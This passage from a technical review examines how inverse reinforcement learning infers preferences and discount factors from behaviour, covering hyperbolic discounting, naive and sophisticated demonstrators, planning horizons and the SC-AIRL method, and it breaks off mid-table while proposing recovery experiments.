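Restricting a model to stop it overfitting is called regularisation. The evidence for using γ in this way is better when an agent observes its rewards. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the planner the true reward but only an estimate of the transition probabilities. They scored its policies at a true γ of 0.99. As the planner's γ increased, its policies kept improving in the estimated environment, but in the real one they improved and then got worse. The best γ rose as the data increased from 2 to 20 samples for each state-action pair.

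Lefebvre and Durand consider the bounds in this earlier work loose because they don't account for the structure of the environment. Their own bound depends on how much an action can change the probabilities of the next state and how much value differs between states. If actions have no effect on the next state, for example, planning with γ = 0 still gives an optimal policy. They also argue that a short horizon may help more when the agent can't observe the full state. Like Jiang and colleagues, they study planning with observed rewards, so their results don't show how well an analyst can infer an unknown reward.

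In imitation, an analyst can regularise the reward directly instead of lowering γ. *RIZE* (2025) uses the reward implied by the learner's estimated values, which is the value of an action minus γ times the value of the next state. It penalises the squared distance between this implied reward and a target. The demonstrator's actions and the learner's have separate targets, which adjust during training, whereas some earlier methods fixed them at 1 and −1. The penalty limits the size of the implied rewards, but it also pulls the rewards for everything the demonstrator does towards the same number. This may help imitation while hiding how much the demonstrator prefers one outcome to another.

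In adversarial imitation learning, an algorithm learns a reward that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, then uses that reward to improve the learner. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows theoretically that a regularised objective can make the error fall faster than the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. The result doesn't depend on choosing a γ below the true one.

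A low γ is also not always necessary for learning efficiently from few demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in deterministic environments, the squared error in the reward's parameters can fall in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do substantially better. This result requires the analyst's model to be correctly specified. An analyst who deliberately sets γ too low violates that condition and loses the guarantee that more demonstrations will bring the estimated parameters closer to the true ones.

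## Discounting that changes with delay

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay d the weight 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. At k = 1 per day, delaying an immediate reward by one day halves its value, but delaying a reward that is already 30 days away by one more day reduces its value by only about 3%.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate the resulting preference reversal with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. The values below are for k = 1.

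| Time of the choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the $100 is due | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| The day the $100 is due | 100 | 55 | $100 |

Any k above 0.1 per day produces this reversal. Evans and colleagues compare it to planning at night to get up early and then sleeping in.

A constant γ can't explain both choices, because preferring the $110 requires a γ above 0.909 and preferring the $100 requires a γ below 0.909, however far away the payments are. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting must therefore treat one choice as an error or suppose that the demonstrator's rewards changed. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals, as Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

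### Naive, sophisticated and resolute demonstrators

If a demonstrator's preferences change over time, its behaviour also depends on what it expects to do later. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example. The demonstrator can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. If it buys the membership, it can then either exercise, for a reward of −16 followed by a reward of 30 at the next step from the benefits, or go home, for a reward of 0.

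At k = 1, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. But once the demonstrator has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. Skalse and Abate define three types of demonstrator that deal with this conflict differently.

| Type | How it chooses | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Carries out the plan that was best at the start | Buys a membership and exercises |
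| Naive | Follows the plan that is best now, wrongly expecting to stick to it | Buys a membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and takes the best action given those | Goes home without buying |

With exponential discounting, all three types behave optimally, so an analyst doesn't need to distinguish them.

An analyst who assumes a constant γ can easily misread the gym example. The sophisticated demonstrator looks impatient, because a demonstrator with the true rewards and a constant γ below about 0.59 would also go home at the start. The naive demonstrator is harder to explain, because paying for a membership and not using it is a loss at any γ. An analyst who assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that going home has zero reward must conclude that the demonstrator doesn't mind paying for memberships.

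### The delay example with hyperbolic weights

In the earlier delay example, a softmax demonstrator chose between a small reward S = 1 now and a commitment to a large reward L = 4 after d steps. If it instead discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, its log-odds of waiting are 4/(1 + d) − 1. Because it commits at the start, its discount curve affects these odds but its type does not.

| Delay | Log-odds of waiting | Change | Ratio to previous change | Log-odds in an exponential model with γ = 0.5, S = 0.33, L = 2.67 |
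|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.67 | | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0.67 | −0.25 |

With exponential discounting, the ratio between successive changes would be γ at every delay. Here it rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.67, because each extra step of delay matters proportionally less than the one before.

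With only the first three delays, the analyst can't detect this. An exponential model has three unknowns, γ, S and L, and fits the three log-odds exactly with γ = 0.5. But it makes the large reward eight times the small one, which is twice the true ratio. A hyperbolic model also fits exactly, and it recovers the true values of k = 1, S = 1 and L = 4.

Choices at the fourth delay can distinguish the curves in theory, but the difference is tiny. The demonstrator waits 45.0% of the time, and the exponential model predicts 45.8%. Even if the analyst knew the probabilities at the other three delays exactly, they would need about 28,000 choices at delay 4 for an 80% chance of rejecting the exponential model at the 5% level. A much longer delay works better, because hyperbolic weights approach zero slowly. At a delay of 20, the demonstrator waits 31% of the time and the exponential model predicts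 42%, so about 150 choices would be enough.

The analyst can also test for a preference reversal by delaying both rewards equally. At delay 4 the demonstrator slightly prefers S. If S arrives after one step and L after five, its log-odds of choosing L become 4/6 − 1/2 = 0.17, so it prefers L. In any exponential model, delaying both rewards by one step multiplies the log-odds by γ, which can't change their sign. The exponential model in the table predicts log-odds of −0.08, and about 500 choices would distinguish this from 0.17.

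### Donuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences and type of discounting together. An agent in the model has a reward for each place it might go, beliefs about the world, a discount parameter k, a noise parameter for softmax choice, and a type. The type determines whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. For an action a in state s that the agent imagines taking d steps from now,

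value(s, a, d) = reward(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value(s′, a′, d + 1).

The two hyperbolic types differ only in how they predict the next action a′. A naive agent predicts a′ with the delay set to d + 1, because it assumes that it will choose by the preferences it has now. A sophisticated agent knows that it will treat the action as immediate when the time comes, so it predicts a′ with the delay set to 0. Both set d to 0 when they actually act.

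The analyst first treats all values of each unknown within a fixed range as equally likely. Bayes' rule then assigns each combination of values a probability proportional to how likely that combination makes the observed path. Evans and colleagues did this on a grid of possible values and summed the probabilities exactly.

Their scenarios take place in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One person takes the shortest route towards the café, then turns into the donut shop next to it. If the two branches are equally good, this is a mistake whatever the person's preferences, because the other branch was closer to the starting point. Another person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

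Suppose a naive person sets off for the café but gives in to a donut shop on the way. A donut is worth 10, k is 1, and at the start the nearest donut shop is 4 steps away and the café is 7 steps away. The direct route to the café passes one step from the other donut shop, at a point 3 steps from the café. The person sets off for the café only if its value V satisfies V/8 > 10/5, so V must be above 16. The person then gives in to the donut shop only if 10/2 > V/4, so V must be below 20. The path therefore shows that the person values the café more than a donut, but less than twice as much.

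Now suppose that a detour of 8 steps avoids the temptation. A sophisticated person takes it only if V/9 > 10/5, so V must be above 18. If V were above 20, the person could walk past the donut shop without stopping and wouldn't need the detour. Taking the detour therefore implies that V is between 18 and 20. Because the detour reaches the same café later, a person with a constant γ would take it only if they enjoyed the walk or made a mistake.

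Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their model's inferences. The model inferred that the person who turned into the donut shop was either naive or very noisy and, if naive, valued the café somewhat more than donuts. The detour had more possible explanations. If the noodle shop on the longer route was closed, the person might have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. In that case, the model inferred a strong liking for noodles only if the person probably believed the shop was open.

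In three episodes, one person ate donuts twice and took the detour to the café once. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows for time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Without that allowance, the model inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, although it rose when Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability. The model also considers only agents that discount hyperbolically or not at all, so the result doesn't show what an analyst would have inferred with a free γ, the alternative most relevant to variable discount factors.

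### Comparing the model with human judges

Nobody knows the true preferences of a fictional pedestrian, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments.

In the first, 120 people saw two episodes suggesting that the person preferred the café, then saw either the turn into the donut shop or the detour. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Evans and colleagues report that giving in to temptation got the highest average rating from people who saw the turn, and avoiding temptation got the highest from those who saw the detour. The other explanations for the turn were that the person wanted variety, preferred donuts or found the café too far away.

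In the second experiment, 31 people saw the donut path and 40 saw the detour, without any earlier episodes, and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains these paths only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, as in the numerical example. For each path, the three most plausible explanations were the same for the people and the model.

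In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut visits and one café visit. Of these, 27 (54%) thought that the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, but that is only one standard error. The correct 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%, so the experiment doesn't establish that most people would infer a preference for the café.

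Together, the experiments show that people readily explain behaviour by temptation when they already have a reason to think the person wanted something else. They are weaker evidence that the inferred preferences are accurate, because the judges' answers and the model could rest on the same mistaken assumptions about behaviour. Evans and colleagues also call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

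### Learning the bias instead of specifying it

Evans and colleagues specified the hyperbolic curve in advance and estimated only its steepness. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether an analyst could learn how the demonstrator plans without specifying its bias in advance. Their simulated demonstrators included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, as well as others that misjudged probabilities or planned only a few steps ahead. The demonstrators moved around a grid with rewards and penalties, and sometimes slipped sideways. The naive discounter stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated discounter took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the small reward.

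Shah and colleagues modeled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They could calculate how small changes in the reward affect the predicted policy, so they could infer the reward by adjusting it until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an unrestricted planner can explain any behaviour with any reward, so Shah and colleagues needed further assumptions to separate planning from preferences. They assumed that each demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, and then tried two approaches. In the first, the analyst knows the reward in some tasks, trains the network on those and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the second, the analyst knows no rewards but assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal, and so keeps the learned planner near to optimal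 planning.

Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator did better, even when the analyst knew some of the true rewards. This was partly due to the network available at the time, and Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve with better networks.

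Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between a fully learned planner and a fixed assumption. A hyperbolic model with an unknown k is one example, since it adds only one parameter and the analyst can still calculate the plans exactly. But assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. They describe a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works through the night and misses the deadline. An analyst who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night.

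### Inferring the discount curve from a known reward

If the analyst already knows the reward, the problem becomes much easier. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl study this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. As described earlier, they derive hyperbolic discounting from uncertainty about a constant risk that the task will end. The weight of a reward at time t is

1/(1 + t/β)^α,

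where α and β describe the agent's initial belief about the risk. At time t, the agent expects a risk of α/(β + t) per unit of time, which falls the longer the task lasts. In an endless task with bounded rewards, α has to be above 1 to ensure that the values stay finite.

The analyst observes when the agent switches from one action to another. At that moment the two actions must have equal value, because the old one was better just before and the new one is better just after. The method therefore searches for the α and β that make the two values as close as possible at all the observed switches. The values are hard to calculate because they depend on time as well as on the state, so Schultheis and colleagues train neural networks to approximate them and their sensitivity to α and β.

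The method was tested on two simulated problems. In one, an agent receives an income and can either spend it for an immediate reward or put it in a bank account to earn interest at a varying rate. The agent spends at first, when the risk that everything will end seems high, and later starts to invest. In the other, an agent can move along a line towards a small reward nearby or a large one further away, and moving has a cost. The agent goes to the small reward, stays for a while, and then leaves for the large one.

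Schultheis and colleagues added random noise to the switching times and calculated the mismatch for 121 combinations of α and β in the bank problem and 225 in the line problem. In both problems, the mismatch was small near the true values and its gradients mostly pointed towards them. Switching times therefore contain information about the discount curve, but these calculations don't show how precise an estimate from a realistic amount of data would be.

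The simulated agents also behave differently from someone tempted by donuts. They always measure delay from the start of the task, which makes them resolute in Skalse and Abate's sense, and they become more patient the longer they survive. With a weight of 1/(1 + t), such an agent on day 0 would take $100 immediately rather than wait a day for $110. On day 10 it would wait, because one more day multiplies the weight by only 11/12. A naive demonstrator, who measures delay from the present, would take the $100 on either day. An analyst who finds a hyperbolic curve therefore still needs to know whether the demonstrator measures delay from the start or from the present.

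This method relies heavily on knowing the reward. If the analyst didn't know how much the agent enjoyed spending, a late switch to investing could mean either that the risk had seemed high or that spending was very rewarding.

### What hyperbolic behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate study what an analyst can infer about the reward from unlimited data when the discount curve is known. They assume softmax choice and tasks that end within a fixed number of steps. Without that limit, a task could have infinite value under hyperbolic discounting, because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity.

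For naive and sophisticated demonstrators, the paper proves that behaviour determines the reward up to a form of potential shaping. Two reward functions give the same policy exactly when, in each state s, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), which can be any function of the state. With exponential discounting, the shaped reward has a simple formula, but here the analyst has to calculate it by working backwards from the end of the task. The paper leaves open how far behaviour determines the reward for resolute demonstrators, because their choices can depend on the time but the reward can't.

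An analyst can also use the backward calculation to find a reward that reproduces any naive softmax policy under any discount curve, as long as the policy gives every action some probability. So if the reward is unrestricted, behaviour in one environment is no evidence that the demonstrator discounts hyperbolically.

Even with the right curve, the remaining ambiguity can matter. In the gym example, the following two reward functions give the same choices for all three types of demonstrator at k = 1.

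| | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 11 |
| Exercise | −16 | −40 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −24 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Value of buying and exercising at k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of buying and exercising at γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −0.7 |

The alternative reward adds 12 for buying a membership and subtracts 24 from the reward for whatever the demonstrator does next. A hyperbolic demonstrator gives the next step half the weight, so the two changes cancel. They don't cancel at γ = 0.9, so an agent that plans with the alternative reward goes home at the start instead of exercising.

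Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal. If the demonstrator's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one state before the task ends, and γ differs from the weight the demonstrator gives to a reward one step away, then every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy at γ. This theorem doesn't cover planning at γ = 0.5 for a demonstrator with k = 1, because the one-step weight is then also 0.5. Another theorem shows that if the two discount curves agree at one delay and differ at a later one, the problem still occurs in some environment. These curves differ at delay 2, where the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4.

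These theorems concern the worst case, like the earlier results on a wrong γ. A penalty on large rewards would favour the true reward in the table.

The theorems matter most when the analyst wants to help the demonstrator act on more stable preferences. Someone then has to decide which preferences count, since the gym member wanted to exercise at the start but not later. One standard is what the demonstrator would choose far in advance. Skalse and Abate show that if one policy has a higher total reward without discounting, a hyperbolic demonstrator who evaluates both policies far enough in advance also prefers it, as does an exponential planner with γ close enough to 1. In the gym example, the true reward for buying and exercising adds up to 13, so by this standard the demonstrator should exercise. The alternative reward adds up to 1, which gives the same answer, but a larger shaping term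 would reverse that answer.

### Whether more data would help

Observing the same choices for longer can't resolve this ambiguity, because Skalse and Abate already assume that the analyst knows the policy exactly. Some knowledge of the reward can. Suppose the gym's demonstrator is naive and makes softmax choices with temperature 1, and the analyst knows that k = 1, that going home always pays 0 and that a membership costs 1. The log-odds of buying are 1 and the log-odds of exercising after buying are −1. Writing E for the reward of exercise and J for its benefits,

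E/2 + J/3 = 2 and E + J/2 = −1.

The only solution is the true one, E = −16 and J = 30. The demonstrator's inconsistency makes a unique solution possible, because the demonstrator weighs exercise against its benefits differently before and after buying the membership. An exponential demonstrator would give E and J the same relative weights both times, so if it preferred to exercise after buying, its choice at the start would add no information about either.

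A choice made further in advance can also distinguish the true reward from the alternative. Suppose the demonstrator decides one step earlier whether to commit to buying the membership and exercising, and committing brings no reward of its own. Its log-odds of committing are −1/2 − 16/3 + 30/4 = 1.67, so it commits 84% of the time. With the alternative reward, the log-odds would be −0.33 and it would commit 42% of the time. For an exponential demonstrator, deciding earlier would only multiply the log-odds by γ, so two rewards that gave the same choice probabilities for the later decision would also give the same probabilities for the earlier one.

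Both methods work because they restrict the reward. If the analyst gives the commitment its own reward, that reward can account for the difference between 1.67 and −0.33. Adding delays to the earlier example has the same limitation, so it helps if S and L stay the same and waiting itself has no reward or penalty.

Observing the demonstrator in several environments with a shared reward could reveal more about that reward. The theorems don't rule this out, because each covers only one environment. As with exponential discounting, the policies from two environments provide at least as many numbers as there are unknown rewards whenever the demonstrator has two or more actions. But this doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Cao and colleagues needed further conditions even for exponential discounting, and Skalse and Abate cite that work without extending it to hyperbolic demonstrators. An analyst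 of real behaviour would also have to estimate the steepness of the discount curve and determine whether the demonstrator was naive, sophisticated or resolute.

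## Planning depth that changes with the situation

Exponential and hyperbolic discounting both give every future reward some weight. A demonstrator can also be short-sighted because it doesn't look beyond a certain number of steps. A short planning horizon and a small discount factor can predict different choices, but researchers often treat them as the same thing, as Yao and colleagues do.

Suppose a demonstrator counts all rewards up to three steps away at full value and ignores any later ones. The table compares its choices with those of two exponential discounters.

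| Options | Looks three steps ahead | γ = 0.96 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 11 after 2 steps | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 now or 1,000 after 5 steps | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

No constant γ explains both choices, because the first requires a γ above 0.953 and the second a γ below 0.398. Hyperbolic discounting can't explain them either, because one choice requires a k below 0.05 and the other a k above 19.8.

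A limited horizon can also reverse preferences, but in the opposite direction to hyperbolic discounting. If 10 is available now and 11 after three steps, the demonstrator sees both and prefers 11. Two steps earlier, it would have seen only the 10 and preferred that. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer the larger reward in advance and switch to the smaller one when that is close. An analyst could therefore distinguish a limited horizon from hyperbolic discounting by offering the same pair of rewards at different distances, provided that waiting itself is neither rewarded nor penalized.

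### Beyond the horizon

Few planners ignore everything beyond their horizon. A chess player who calculates four moves ahead still judges whether the resulting position is good. The effect of a limited horizon therefore depends on how the demonstrator values outcomes beyond it.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues note that MacGlashan and Littman (2015) assumed that rewards beyond the planning horizon are zero. Barnes and colleagues instead assume that a traveller considers many possible routes for the first H steps and only the best route from there to the destination. They don't discount future rewards, so a traffic jam 50 steps away counts as much as one on the next street.

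The horizon controls how the model counts alternatives. In the earlier example, two of the three equally good routes share their first stretch of road. The model gives that road a probability of two thirds if the two routes split within the horizon and one half if they split beyond it. An infinite horizon gives maximum entropy IRL, while a horizon of one step gives softmax choice based on the best route through each next road.

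Barnes and colleagues tested the method on recorded trips in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the share of trips for which each method's best version predicted the exact route.

| Horizon | Cars | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.88% | 55.46% |
| Finite, with length tuned | 50.30% | 55.64% |
| Infinite | 50.07% | 54.90% |

A ten-step horizon gave the most accurate routes and took much less time to train than an infinite one. The average car trip had about 100 road segments, so ten steps covered about a tenth of it. The advantage over the next-best method was tiny, though, and the p-values were 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for mopeds and scooters.

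Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many routes nearby and approximate the rest. The infinite-horizon model was also harder to fit, with sudden jumps in its error that a finite horizon avoids, so part of the difference could be numerical. Either way, the result doesn't show that travellers ignore distant rewards, because the model always includes those rewards.

### One reward and several depths

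Barnes and colleagues used the same horizon everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets it change with the situation. The paper's method, SC-AIRL, builds on adversarial IRL, a form of the adversarial imitation learning described earlier.

For each participant, the method trains one reward function and four policies. Each policy has a planning depth h and its own critic, a neural network that estimates the value of future states. In each training round, the four policies act in the simulator, and a discriminator compares an equal mix of their actions with the participant's. The method uses this comparison to update the shared reward function, then trains each policy on the updated reward. It estimates an action's value by adding the rewards recorded over the next h steps to the critic's estimate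 of the rewards after that.

After this training, Kim and colleagues freeze the reward and the policies and fit a router, a small network that gives each depth a weight in each state. The predicted probability of an action is

P(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) πₕ(a|s), summed over the depths h,

where p(h|s) is the router's weight on depth h and πₕ is the policy trained at that depth. The router maximises the likelihood of the participant's actions. If a participant's choices near a car resemble those of the depth-2 policy, for example, the router gives that policy more weight near cars.

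Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reproduce a cut-off after h steps, since exponential weights are positive at every delay while truncated weights are zero from step h onwards. But the proof covers only the rewards that the policy adds up explicitly, and the critic supplies the value of everything after that. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if the critic were exact, every depth would give the same expected advantage for each action. All four policies would then learn from the same discounted values, with γ fixed at 0.99.

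Depth therefore matters only because the critics are imperfect. It is also a training setting, and once trained, each policy maps the current state directly to action probabilities without simulating the next h steps. A policy trained at depth 2 could still have learned to avoid distant dangers through its critic, so "depth 2" doesn't mean that a participant looks only two steps ahead.

### Crossing roads and overtaking cars

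Kim and colleagues tested the method on two computer tasks. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across roads within 30 seconds. They scored points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost points if a car hit them. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane road, scoring more at higher speeds, until they crashed, ran out of fuel or overtook every other car. These data came from an earlier study by Lee and colleagues. The planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, for drivers.

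The test data came from 8 of the 40 maps that all the pedestrians shared and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, so each model was tested on new situations for the same person, not on new people. The table gives averages over several training runs. Accuracy is the share of actions taken that the model rated most likely, and log loss is now based on the probability it gave to those actions (lower is better).

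| Model | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian log loss | Driver accuracy | Driver log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Mixture fixed at the start of each episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Mixture that changes with the state | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

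The full method clearly improves on standard adversarial IRL in both tasks. It also behaves more like the participants when it controls the pedestrian. The standard model's share of steps spent waiting was 15.5 percentage points too low, and the new method reduced this gap to 4.9 points.

The improvement is less impressive when compared with simple benchmarks. Drivers did nothing at 79.4% of the test steps, so always predicting "do nothing" would be more accurate than the full method. The method's predicted probabilities are also poor. Assigning equal probability to all five actions gives a log loss of 1.61, barely worse than the method's 1.58 for pedestrians. Using the overall frequency of each action would give at most 1.27 for pedestrians and about 0.77 for drivers. Behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, did better than the full method on both accuracy and log loss in both tasks.

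### How much comes from variable depth

Of the 9.8-point gain in pedestrian accuracy, 6.1 points came from switching to a single depth, 0.7 from mixing depths with one setting per episode, and 3.0 from letting the mixture change with the state. Even the single-depth result doesn't isolate the effect of truncation, because Kim and colleagues took that policy from the full four-policy system. A short depth may also help by limiting overfitting, as a low γ can.

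The driving task had more detailed comparisons. The next table follows one training run, in which all three mixtures use the same four policies.

| Model | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 62.4% | 4.39 |
| Same, without potential shaping | 64.6% | 4.38 |
| One depth, 12 steps | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Four depths, equal weights | 68.8% | 1.53 |
| Four depths, fitted constant weights | 69.4% | 1.51 |
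| Four depths, weights that change with the state | 72.0% | 1.44 |

Letting the weights change with the state accounted for 2.6 of the 9.6 points gained in accuracy, but only about 2% of the improvement in log loss. Mixing the policies equally added 3.7 points and reduced log loss far more. One likely reason is that a single policy incurs a huge loss when the participant takes an action to which it gave almost no probability, while a mixture avoids this if any of its policies gave that action a reasonable probability.

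In the same run, fixing the mixture at the start of each episode gave 67.4% accuracy, worse than equal weights, so it is a weak comparison for the state-dependent mixture. The 3.0-point gain for pedestrians may also be an overestimate.

The missing comparison is a mixture of four policies with the same depth. Separately trained networks make different mistakes, so mixing them could improve predictions even if depth didn't matter. A router could also learn which network works best in which state. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit of mixing, or even of state-dependent weights, comes from differences in depth.

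### Anxiety, impulsivity and delay discounting

Kim and colleagues also asked whether inferred depth was related to personality. Depth variability measures how much a participant's inferred depth depends on the state. Depth shift is the average inferred depth near a vehicle minus the average in safer states.

| Measures compared | Task | Correlation | After adjusting for task score |
|---|---|---|---|
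| Depth variability and anxiety | Pedestrian | −0.295 (p = 0.033) | −0.225 (p = 0.108) |
| Depth shift and motor impulsivity | Pedestrian | −0.175 (p = 0.214) | −0.245 (p = 0.080) |
| Depth shift and motor impulsivity | Driving | 0.290 (p = 0.048) | 0.423 (p = 0.003) |

The link with anxiety depends on how long the router is trained. A router that stopped training earlier predicted new pedestrian actions slightly better, with a log loss of 1.50 instead of 1.58, but its correlation with anxiety was only −0.08. Kim and colleagues chose the longer training partly because it gave more consistent depth measures across training runs.

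They also simulated participants whose mixture of depths never changed with the state. The method still found depth variability in their behaviour, and this false variability correlated at −0.24 with the real participants' anxiety scores. The original correlation could therefore reflect each participant's overall mixture of depths, even if their foresight did not change between situations.

The evidence for impulsivity is stronger in the driving task. When Kim and colleagues removed state-dependent depth from simulated drivers, the correlation mostly disappeared. But individual drivers' depth shifts reproduced poorly, with an average correlation of 0.20 between training runs.

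The correlations also differ in sign between tasks. Near vehicles, inferred depth fell on average for pedestrians and rose for drivers. Kim and colleagues interpret the correlations to mean that more impulsive people shift further in the usual direction for each task. However, the deeper driving policies braked more and crashed less, so a higher inferred depth near another car may simply mean that the driver behaved more cautiously there.

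Participants in both studies also completed a delay-discounting task. The pedestrians made 20 choices between smaller immediate and larger delayed payments, from which Kim and colleagues estimated their discount rates. They do not report whether these rates correlate with inferred depth. The comparison would be useful, although patience about money need not predict foresight in a road crossing that lasts 30 seconds. A more direct test, which Kim and colleagues suggest, would be to put the same person under time pressure and see whether the inferred depth changes.

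### The inferred reward

The new method predicted actions better but learned much the same reward as standard adversarial IRL. The rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from repeated runs of a single method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. Changing the planning model therefore altered the pedestrians' inferred rewards a little more than retraining did, and made no clear difference for drivers.

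This agreement doesn't show that either reward is accurate, because both methods used the same demonstrations and similar reward networks and so could share the same errors. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the reward as the participants' true reward or use it in environments with different dynamics. Their simulations held the policies fixed and tested whether the method could recover the router's depth measures, but not whether it could recover a known reward.

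They also supplied part of the reward themselves. During training, every adversarial IRL policy received a penalty for collisions, and the pedestrian policies also received a bonus for finishing early and a penalty for running out of time. If a trained policy avoids cars, some of that avoidance comes from the added penalty, so not all of it can count as a preference inferred from the participant.

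A further problem would arise if the method imitated a participant perfectly. With no shaping term, the discriminator gives the probability that an action came from the participant as

D(s, a) = exp R(s, a) / [exp R(s, a) + P(a|s)].

If the discriminator could no longer distinguish the model from the participant, its output would equal one half everywhere. This requires R(s, a) = log P(a|s), so the learned reward would be the logarithm of the participant's action probabilities. As explained earlier, that reward reproduces the behaviour at any γ, including γ = 0, so it could not be used to infer how far ahead the participant looked.

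Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrian states into ten groups by position and distance from cars. The learned reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten groups, although participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. The reward therefore didn't simply match how often participants chose each action, but without a known true reward, we can't tell whether the difference reflects their preferences or errors in the model.

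## Experiments that would separate better preferences from better fit

A recovery test in simulation would supply the true reward that Kim and colleagues lacked for checking their results. Several of the papers described so far ran such tests, but none compared a free γ with several fixed values on fit, discount factor recovery, reward recovery and transfer together.

### A recovery test with a control

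The environments should be small, with perhaps 50 to 100 states, so that the researcher can calculate the best policy exactly. The true reward should be a weighted sum of about five known features, because if each state could have any reward, one demonstrator's behaviour would fit every γ, and a free γ could not be expected to help. Every method should get the true transition probabilities, because Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in them can be as harmful in the worst case as an error in γ.

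The test needs at least six arms, which all see the same demonstrations.

| Arm | What the analyst estimates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| γ fixed at 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | Reward | Shows what the usual practice achieves |
| γ fixed at the truth | Reward | Shows the most that knowing γ could add |
| Free γ | Reward and one γ | Tests joint estimation |
| Free γ for each demonstrator | Shared reward and several γs | Tests whether differences in patience help |
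| Hyperbolic | Reward and k | Tests a curve that changes with delay |
| Free choice noise, γ fixed at 0.95 | Reward and a noise parameter | Shows whether any extra parameter helps |

For the last arm, a lapse rate works better than a free softmax temperature, which adds no flexibility if the rewards can have any scale. The lapse rate is the probability that the demonstrator ignores the values and picks an action at random. If several demonstrators share a reward, each can also have its own temperature, which makes a fairer control for the arm with several γs.

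The comparison depends heavily on which fixed values the researcher includes. In the earlier delay example, S = 1, L = 4 and γ = 0.5, and the analyst sees n choices at each of three delays. By a standard large-sample approximation, estimating all three numbers gives S a standard error of 11.7/√n. Fixing γ at 0.6 makes the estimate of S about 0.37 too high on average but cuts its standard error to 3.2/√n, so it gives a more accurate S until n reaches about 900. Fixing γ at 0.9 is worse than estimating it at any sample size, because S comes out about 6 too high and the standard error rises to 14.5/√n. A study that compared a free γ only with 0.9 would overstate the advantage of estimation over a sensible guess.

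### Demonstrators that do and don't match the model

Each arm should face some demonstrators that it describes correctly and some that it doesn't.

| Simulated demonstrator | Arms with the right model |
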